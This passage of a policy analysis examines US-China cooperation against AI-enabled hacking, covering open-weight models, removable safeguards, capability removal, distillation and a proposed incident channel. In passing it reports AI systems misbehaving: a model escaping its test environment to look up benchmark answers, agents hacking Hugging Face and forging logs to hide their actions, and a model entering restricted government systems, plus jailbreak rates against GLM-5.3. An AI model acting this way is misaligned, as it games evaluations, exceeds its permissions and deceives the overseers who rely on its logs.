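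On 2 December the NSA called discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026). It urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, while the price of bitcoin plunged (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026).

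Anthropic had just published a separate paper on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, so some people worried about both current encryption and the algorithms meant to replace it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that officials have not revealed whether the secret discovery breaks any current standard or only weakens the assumptions behind it. Withholding the details kept them from attackers but left bank managers unable to judge how urgently to act.

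The NSA both protects American networks and intercepts foreign communications, and these two jobs conflict here. A government that could break a common form of encryption might read messages it had recorded years earlier, and would gain most if its targets were slow to switch to another form. The NSA publicly urged a faster switch, which also helps its targets. But the companies will not say exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long the government knew before it warned anyone.

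Britain learned more than the public did. The United States briefed Britain's cyber agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, The Record reported in December. Chinese institutions appear to have relied on the public announcements. They could at least learn from these what to do, since the American post-quantum standards are public and anyone can adopt them.

Secrecy may not last long. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a 30 November report in which researchers at universities in Finland and China credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. The researchers rated 25 of the weaknesses critical. There is no sign that these are the weaknesses the American companies found, but Chinese models can evidently help with similar work.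 Anthropic and OpenAI likewise observed that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

### Whether to give Chinese defenders access

Supporters of access can argue that security failures in China can harm other countries. Criminals use hijacked computers in one country to attack targets in another, and ransomware that stops a Chinese factory can leave its American customers without parts. Chinese engineers also help maintain open-source software that Americans use. If Chinese developers will soon have comparable models anyway, exclusion gains the United States only a few months and gives Beijing another reason to doubt that Washington wants both countries to be safer.

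The main objection is that a model that can search a bank's own software for flaws can also search everyone else's. Anthropic could monitor how a Chinese customer used the model, but could not control what happened to the results. Under the 48-hour rule, a Chinese company that found a flaw in its own product would have to report it to the government, which also shelters and employs hackers. Access might also help Chinese developers copy the model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this.

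Brookings accepts that access might help Chinese defenders but would keep it off the agenda for US-China talks. It quotes the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who calls the idea "politically radioactive" in the United States. That political judgement could change after a serious attack that hurt both countries, but the technical objection would remain.

Under a more limited arrangement, an American company could keep the model, search a Chinese company's code for vulnerabilities, and return only the repairs. But the Chinese company would have to trust a firm that works closely with the US government. In June Anthropic promised to take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, so a Chinese bank could reasonably fear that the NSA would learn about flaws in its software. American companies have a similar worry about the Chinese ministry.

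A simpler approach would be for each country's developers to equip that country's defenders. This requires no trust between rivals and fits the Carnegie Endowment's idea of improving safety in parallel, but it leaves each government with a tool it can use for spying.

### Whether to warn them in advance

Warning a rival about a model reveals much less than sharing the model itself. Before releasing a model that is much better at hacking, an American developer could tell Chinese authorities roughly what it can do and which kinds of equipment need updating first. Hospitals and power companies often take weeks to install updates, so even a month's notice could prevent some damage. The warning might also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If attacks on China rose suddenly after an American release, a Chinese government that already expected criminals to misuse the model would be less likely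 to blame Washington.

Opponents can reply that the same notice would reach China's intelligence services. A spy agency that expects defenders to find the flaws it has kept secret within a month has a strong reason to use them immediately. The warning would also reveal how far American developers had got. It could easily be too vague to help. The public warnings about cryptography told people to change their systems without saying which were weak, and still caused a panic.

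Security researchers already have a better routine for individual flaws. They tell the software's maker privately, wait for a fix and then publish, so that all users get the warning and the fix together. Chinese users of American software can benefit without any special treatment.

The routine is harder to follow when the manufacturer is Chinese. Suppose an American company uses Mythos to find a serious flaw in a Chinese router that thousands of European offices use. Only the manufacturer can repair it properly, but the manufacturer must report the flaw to the Chinese government within 48 hours, probably long before a repair is ready. If the American company stays silent, the offices remain exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. The two governments could promise not to exploit flaws reported this way until users had time to install the repair. Neither could easily check that the other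 kept its promise, though a sudden run of break-ins through a newly reported flaw would arouse suspicion.

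## Chinese open-weight models and safeguards that users can remove

Anthropic could cut off every user of Fable 5 in June 2026 because the model ran on servers it controlled. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently gives up this power and can no longer monitor users or stop them from removing the safeguards.

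Because users can remove their safeguards, open-weight models are the hardest problem for any plan to deny AI to terrorists and criminals. One release can supply attackers everywhere. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight models, so an agreement with one or two of them would still leave attackers at least five others to choose from.

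The largest open-weight models are hard to run, however. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights and needs far more computing power than an ordinary office has. Many users therefore rent such models from hosting companies. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported in August that the hosting company Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, twice what OpenAI's own service for software developers handled in late March. Governments could ask hosting companies to check their customers and block dangerous requests. That would restore some control over people who never handle the weights themselves, though a well-funded gang could still rent servers and run its own copy of the model without a host's filters.

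### Why so many people want open weights

An organisation that runs a model on its own computers can adapt it to a particular job and doesn't have to send its data to the developer, who cannot later change or withdraw the model. These advantages matter a lot to people whom large AI companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. A model small enough for a phone is unlikely to be much use to a serious hacker, so an agreement limited to the most capable models could leave such projects unrestricted.

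Open models can help defenders too. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the company's staff tried to investigate with closed American models, but the safeguards blocked them. They used a Chinese open-weight model instead, as Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Delangue's argument that control of AI by a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. At the same Security Council meeting, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Foreign customers had lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June.

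China's companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July, write that almost all Chinese models are open and that China hopes to embed them in technology at home and abroad. A foreign bank that would not send its records to a server in Beijing might still run a Chinese model on its own machines. Lower prices also help open models compete. In September, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the best closed model on a general index of ability, at 60 per cent of the price.

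Cloutier and colleagues note the fear that cheap open models will destroy the profit margins of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies would gain if governments restricted open weights, while Moonshot and Hugging Face would lose, so what any of them says about the risks may reflect its financial interests.

American policy has favoured openness under both parties. A Biden administration report of July 2024 recommended no restrictions on open models, and President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said they had "geostrategic value" and promised a supportive environment for them. In August 2026 the administration appeared to be considering rules for open models as they approached the abilities of closed ones, but Mozilla reported in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. American companies still publish weights, as Amazon did for its Ergo model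 on 1 December.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the company's unusually frank account of the model's hacking ability, which rose steadily during training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It removed both for the open release but kept ordinary programming tasks.

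The company then measured the effect by giving each model recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, and allowing three attempts to write a working exploit. The models received the source code and a short hint, so the test was easier than finding a flaw unaided. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores for two other models on the same test.

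| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and they may hinder an attacker very little. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the released model would succeed on about 43 per cent of single attempts and the version without the removals on about 54 per cent. An attacker could make up the difference by trying four or five times instead of three. In practice, some tasks are probably beyond the released model however often it tries, so the removals may help more than this calculation suggests.

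Moonshot's stated aim was the modest one of not letting open weights extend the limits of hacking ability, and it said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By the company's own figures, the removals also left K3.1 Pro behind DeepSeek's model. Attackers can pick whichever open model is best, and without the removals the best open score in the table would have been 90.5 per cent instead of 85.7. The removals therefore lowered the best score available to attackers on this test by about five points, rather than by the nine and a half points that K3.1 Pro lost.

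The released model is still very good at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that, on one network, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to show which is better. Neither model finished the hardest network, and none of the networks had staff trying to stop the attack. But K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and judging by these tests, it gives the public roughly the same hacking capability that Anthropic restricted to selected defenders in June.

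Moonshot did show that a Chinese developer will accept a lower score on a dangerous skill and publish the evidence. It may have felt pressure to do so, because the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and K3 had drawn scrutiny in August after escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. Moonshot also gave up little, since it reported that K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a programming test. A company might behave differently if greater safety meant a noticeably worse product.

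In August, Z.ai, another Chinese developer, chose instead to delay publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards and let selected security partners use the model. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It presented the release as an "open shield" for defenders and said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, but acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights. The delay gave its partners a head start, but many hospitals need more than two weeks to install an update.

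In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but others have confirmed that the model is useful to attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser after the fixes became public but before users received them.

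Voluntary restraint therefore depends on every leading open developer making a similar choice at about the same time. As a useful step towards this, Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same comparison, with and without the removed data. Governments could make that request without agreeing on a limit, and the answers would show what each company had been willing to give up.

### Training a model without dangerous knowledge

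Researchers have had more success at removing biological knowledge. In August 2025 a team from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and other institutions published *Deep Ignorance*, which tested whether a model is harder to make dangerous if information about a danger is kept out of its training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and filtered the training data for some of them. They used a list of keywords to pick out documents that might help with biological threats, and a small AI model then judged the ones that needed a closer look. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

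The team then simulated an attack by retraining the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining. Earlier methods, which try to suppress dangerous knowledge after a model has acquired it, had usually failed within a few dozen steps. The filtered models performed as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

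A filtered model could still use dangerous information if a user supplied the text or connected the model to a search tool that found it. The models were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger one might work out more of what the filter had removed. The same month, Anthropic reported weaker results from an experiment that filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtering cut a model's margin over random guessing on dangerous questions by about a third.

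Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology. A good programmer doesn't need to know how to culture a virus, but anyone who understands how a program manages memory already knows much of what an exploit requires. Moonshot AI also started with a model that was already trained. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls K3.1 Pro a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security. Anyone who wants to teach a model to hack can also set it exercises and have a computer check whether the exploit works, whereas checking a biological procedure takes a laboratory.

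An agreement on training data would therefore do better to start with biology. Filtering biology data is cheap, developers seem to lose little by it, and retraining does not quickly undo it. Washington and Beijing could recommend the practice to their companies without either revealing its data. A developer could keep an unfiltered version on its own servers for biologists who need the missing knowledge, and check who uses it.

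### How much time restricted access buys

After a closed model arrives, defenders have until the release of an equally capable open one to prepare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a general score to when the weights of an open model with the same score became public. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

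The lag in hacking appears to be longer. In its July study, AISI compared Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it, and in a long simulated attack, about as well as one almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second result less because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The institute's December tests suggest that the gap has since held roughly steady, while the models anyone can download have become better at hacking.

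The Mythos models show more directly how much time Anthropic gained by restricting access. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and the weights of a model with comparable results became public 148 days later. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models as capable as April's Mythos Preview had also arrived, after about five months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, is a little more reassuring. It places GLM-5.3 at the level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If that gap is measured from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model had not quite caught up with Mythos Preview.

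Even a few extra months can help a good deal if defenders work quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that they repair half of the remaining flaws every three months. If an equivalent open model arrives after ten months, 10 per cent of the flaws are left, compared with 20 per cent after seven months and 40 per cent after four. Real repairs look much slower, since Anthropic's public ledger marked only about 4 per cent of the flaws as fixed. At that pace, an extra month of secrecy achieves little, and governments may do more good by paying people to fix the software.

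Raschka compares only models that the public could use, so a laboratory may have had an equally capable one in private for months. The figures are also not forecasts, and the lag could widen if closed developers make another large advance or Chinese companies run short of chips. But Data Governance Signal reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects models as capable as today's best closed ones to be openly available in 2027. Restricted access is therefore best treated as a head start of about half a year, which developers can renew only by building more capable models.

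### The quarrel over distillation

US officials believe Chinese developers have kept up partly by distillation, which means training their models on the answers of stronger American ones. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Michael Kratsios had already accused Moonshot of improving Kimi K3 by training it on Fable's best answers, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

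Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Developers everywhere use it, often to make smaller versions of their own models, and it is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing products, so a company that distills those models can break its contract.

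The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. According to The Decoder, K3's weak results on hacking tests support the accusation. This is plausible because Fable's safeguards block many answers about hacking, so a model trained on its answers would learn less about hacking than about other subjects. K3.1 Pro's much higher score is harder to explain by distillation. Moonshot attributes the score to its own further training. If that is right, Chinese developers can now produce strong hacking models without copying the skill from American ones.

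For an agreement about non-state actors, the dispute matters mainly because it affects the lag. If ending distillation added three months to the lead in the illustration above, it would halve the number of flaws still unfixed when an equivalent model became public. It might also reduce the risk that a developer copies much of a model's skill without its safeguards. Beijing, however, would see a promise to stop as a concession that slows Chinese industry. American companies can do something about the problem on their own by checking who their customers are and closing accounts that send suspicious patterns of questions.

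### Whether talks should cover open models

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Axios on 16 September 2026 that the talks with China would cover both open and closed models. In May he had described the aim as making sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Anyone can download a model once its weights are published, so talks that ignored open models could hardly achieve that aim.

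MacCarthy and Schonander would include open models but limit what the two sides discuss. They see securing a model that users can modify as an unsolved technical problem on which both countries could usefully work together. They think pressing China to restrict open releases would be a mistake, because Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies on the pretext of safety, and because it would contradict what Washington tells its own developers. They also rule out trades, such as offering China better chips in return for limits on open models.

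The two positions are compatible if "cover" means sharing methods of filtering and testing, and if those methods work well enough. For hacking, they currently don't. K3.1 Pro is the best public example of a developer trying to reduce the danger before release, and it still matched Mythos 5. A government that considers such a model too dangerous for criminals to have must ask for its release to be delayed or withheld, which MacCarthy and Schonander want to avoid.

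China might have its own reasons to agree to a delay. Chinese hospitals and power companies are vulnerable to attacks that use the same downloadable models, and Beijing already controls its AI companies closely in other ways. A starting point could be Moonshot's principle of keeping its models less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months. This delays releases without capping capability, so open models could keep improving. The two governments might recommend a longer wait, perhaps six months, for the few models that pass an agreed level of hacking ability, and leave all other open models alone.

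That delay would seriously hurt a company whose rivals release something better every few months, and it would mostly affect Chinese companies because they publish most of the strongest open models. Amazon and other American developers of open models would have to accept the same rule. Closed developers would face no equivalent delay, and Beijing would quickly point this out. Washington could respond by requiring strict safeguards on closed models of similar ability, although their developers could keep selling them in the meantime.

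Compliance would at least be easy to check. Anyone can download an open model and test it, as British and American government evaluators have already done with models from Moonshot and Z.ai, whereas inspecting a closed model requires the developer's permission. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), appeared 22 days after the model's release. Such a test comes too late to prevent a dangerous release, but the other government could use it to decide whether to keep holding back its own developers.

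## The US–China talks on AI, from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

Washington and Beijing would need official talks to agree on recommending a delay in open releases, and such talks have been few and short. At a summit in California in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. The next official session on AI came in September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations.

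### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The United States sent technical experts to Geneva, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander's essay for Brookings, the meeting focused on military uses of AI but drifted into politics and trade.

Each side published its own summary. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said that they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Each government mainly complained about the other rather than about terrorists or criminals. They announced no date for a second round.

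In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this statement in their written accounts of the meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander see it as a model for later understandings because each country was following a policy it already preferred. Diplomats only had to negotiate when and where to announce it.

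The United States gave up very little by announcing this policy, which it had already adopted in 2022. Neither country can check that the other is keeping its word. Both remain free to use AI in the systems that warn of incoming missiles, and a leader with ten minutes to decide may simply accept the computer's output.

### Bessent's protocol against non-state actors

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the official talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" of best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors, which sounded much like Chan's proposal. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, which requires the two sides to meet but, unlike a protocol, doesn't set out what each should do.

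Beijing may have had its own reasons to want more than a meeting. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that China first suspected Claude Mythos was American hype, or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. China then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and withhold them, leaving Chinese telecommunications and logistics exposed. Lee thinks this gives China a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, escalating cyberattacks and crisis communication. But the fear Lee describes is largely of American power, and an agreement about criminals would do little to relieve it.

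Chinese commentators also distrusted American motives. Asia Times (2026) reported that they thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. They expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI further.

### The September talks and the two official texts

In early September Reuters described a tentative American agenda in a report published by The Jerusalem Post as *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. Washington wanted the two countries to cooperate in monitoring attacks directed by AI. It had also suggested asking American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. But it also planned to raise distillation, and it was worried that China would soon have a model as capable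 as Mythos. Joint monitoring could protect both countries from criminals, but resolving the complaint about distillation would require China to give something up.

Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Afterwards he said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two men had discussed AI issues. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that he hoped the two sides would agree on the main risks, and that he named runaway AI agents and non-state actors among them.

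On 24 September China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI at that round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had therefore already met once for the dialogue when Trump and Xi announced it.

The White House published its announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI, which are nearly identical. Both provide for a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and for a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Neither mentions non-state actors, hacking,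 weapons or the testing of models.

The two governments' accounts differ in small but informative ways. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese ministry wrote "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese ministry went on calling it AI. Their different accounts of what they agreed to call the technology are a reason for some caution about any unwritten agreement on harder questions.

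The United States and China may also want different things from a dialogue on "risks and benefits". China described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Beijing could easily take "benefits" to include access to American chips.

The leaders' remarks also differed in emphasis. Xi said at the summit that AI should always remain under human control. Trump had said earlier that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

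### Bessent's November speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, in New York, that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings, and that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

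China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) quotes him calling in general terms for wider cooperation, including in technology, and for managing differences carefully. The specific proposals it reports, on testing and alerts, came from Bessent.

Two days later *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, supported dialogue to prevent misuse of AI. But it accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

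Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address its security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but Trump did not specifically define the term.

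The next day Bessent announced what sounded like a much larger agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Bessent appears to be the only public source for this agreement. Xi's position in Shenzhen, as reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), was the more general one that AI should remain under human control.

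Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. A ship's defences may have to fire at an incoming missile faster than a person can react, which would break a rule covering every military decision. A rule covering only major operations might permit that, and might even let a swarm of drones choose its own targets once a commander had ordered the attack. Until the governments publish a text, nobody can tell which rule they accepted, or whether both accepted the same one.

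### What the two governments have written and done

The table separates the commitments that both governments put in writing from those that only American officials described.

| Commitment | In both governments' texts? | Known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Yes | A shared statement, with no way to verify it |
| Protocol on non-state actors, May 2026 | No, described by Bessent | No published protocol |
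| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Yes | One session, during the September trade talks |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Yes | No announcement that it is operating |
| Exchange of testing practices, November 2026 | No, described by Bessent | No announced exchange |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | No, described by Bessent | No published text |

It is uncertain whether the dialogue's November session took place. In September Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. A week before the end of November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session since, although they may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange.

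At their May summit, the leaders agreed to set up the Board of Trade. It held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced this six days later, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). If officials had held a separate session on AI, one of the governments would probably have announced that too.

Non-state actors have also become less prominent in the talks. They were the stated purpose of Bessent's protocol in May, and he named them again in September. Press accounts of his November speech instead mention testing, human judgement and incident alerts, and the main achievement he claimed from Shenzhen concerned the two countries' militaries. He has not said he dropped the subject, and an exchange about testing could cover whether a model helps terrorists. But neither government has included non-state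 actors in a published text about the dialogue, so either could leave them out without breaking a written promise.

### What the incident channel leaves undefined

Bessent has described the incident channel in different ways. In September he spoke of AI incidents that could affect national security. By November he was describing it as a way for each government to warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

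The difference matters if the attackers are criminals. Suppose a gang downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to shut down American hospitals. The harm might be large enough to affect national security, but it is unclear whether Beijing would have to treat the gang's copy as one of its own models. The Chinese developer would probably know nothing about the attack. Bessent's later description is therefore a better fit for a model that escapes from a company than for one that criminals have downloaded.

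Even for escaped models, the governments have not said how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. In June, an OpenAI model entered restricted parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise, although the company found no evidence that it had opened records about individuals. The attack on Hugging Face in July involved nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models. A low threshold would require each government to tell its rival about many of its companies' embarrassing failures, while a high one might delay a warning until after the damage was done.

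The United States and the Soviet Union addressed a similar problem in a 1971 agreement. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised to warn the other if its early-warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk. The threshold for reporting was the danger that a misunderstanding could lead to war. An AI version might cover any AI system that is outside its developer's control and attacking computers, and any attack that the other government could reasonably mistake for an act of war.

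The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which states adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, is also a good precedent for the contents of an alert. It lists what a government must report, including the time and place of the accident, its nature, its probable cause and the protective measures taken or planned. A comparable AI alert could name the model, the time the incident began, the networks affected and whether the model was still running. It would not need to explain how the model got into those networks, the detail most useful to another attacker.

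A government might still hesitate to report, because the alert could look like an admission of guilt. Bessent has held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests he would treat a similar attack on China as a company's fault rather than the US government's. Beijing might not accept that distinction. The two sides could make prompt reporting easier by agreeing that sending an alert is not in itself an admission of legal responsibility.

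They have not announced who would staff the channel either. The Treasury leads the talks for the United States, but it doesn't monitor AI models or defend most civilian networks. He Lifeng has a similar economic role in China. Neither is an obvious source of the technical support that Chan thinks a hotline needs.

A working crisis line is useless if one side refuses to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. In September 2026 the two armed forces agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an AI system attacked a military network, officials would need to know already which channel to use.

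The governments also have to decide what to do after an alert. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argued that they lack a common understanding of how to respond, and that one might mistake a technical failure for an attack. If Washington warned Beijing that an American model was spreading through Chinese networks, Chinese engineers might want its access codes or help from the company that built it. American engineers might want to enter Chinese computers to stop it, which Beijing could regard as a second attack.

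### A criminal attack disguised as a Chinese one

Criminals could create the same confusion on purpose. Suppose a gang steals payment data from water companies in three American states, then shuts down the companies' computers to hide the theft. It has rented servers in Guangzhou under a false name and copied the methods of a known group of Chinese government hackers. The attack happens during a dispute over Taiwan, and American analysts estimate a 60 per cent chance that Beijing is responsible.

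Washington could use the channel to give Beijing the times of the attack and the addresses of the servers, and ask it to preserve the records. Washington would probably not explain how the analysts recognised the hackers' methods, because Chinese spies could use the explanation to avoid detection. Beijing would have to identify the hosting company, obtain its customer records and find out whether any Chinese agency was involved. The Ministry of State Security might be best placed to do this, but it would also be one of the main suspects.

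A bare denial would not change the estimate, but evidence might. Assume that an innocent Chinese government would have a 70 per cent chance of finding convincing records within six hours, and a guilty one a 10 per cent chance of forging them. If the records arrive, the probability that Beijing is responsible falls from 60 per cent to

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 0.18.

If they do not arrive in time, the probability rises to

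(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.82.

These figures are invented, but they show a real danger that an innocent government will look guilty if it fails to answer quickly, and guiltier still if Washington expects a fast reply. If Washington knew that an innocent Beijing would find the records only 20 per cent of the time, silence would raise the probability only to about 63 per cent. Both sides would therefore benefit from practising with harmless incidents, so that each learns how fast the other can work.

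The records could be false. The agents that attacked Hugging Face forged logs to hide their actions, and a Chinese official could pass on forged logs in good faith. It would help if Beijing also shut down the servers while American engineers watched to see whether the attack stopped. This might limit the damage while investigators continued, but it would not prove that Beijing was innocent, since a guilty government could do the same.

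A gang could also make an attack on China look American. If it attacked a Chinese bank using a Claude model accessed through an illegal reseller, Anthropic might hold the best evidence of who was responsible. The White House would need the company's help, perhaps at short notice, and would have to decide how much of a customer's data it could lawfully share with Beijing.

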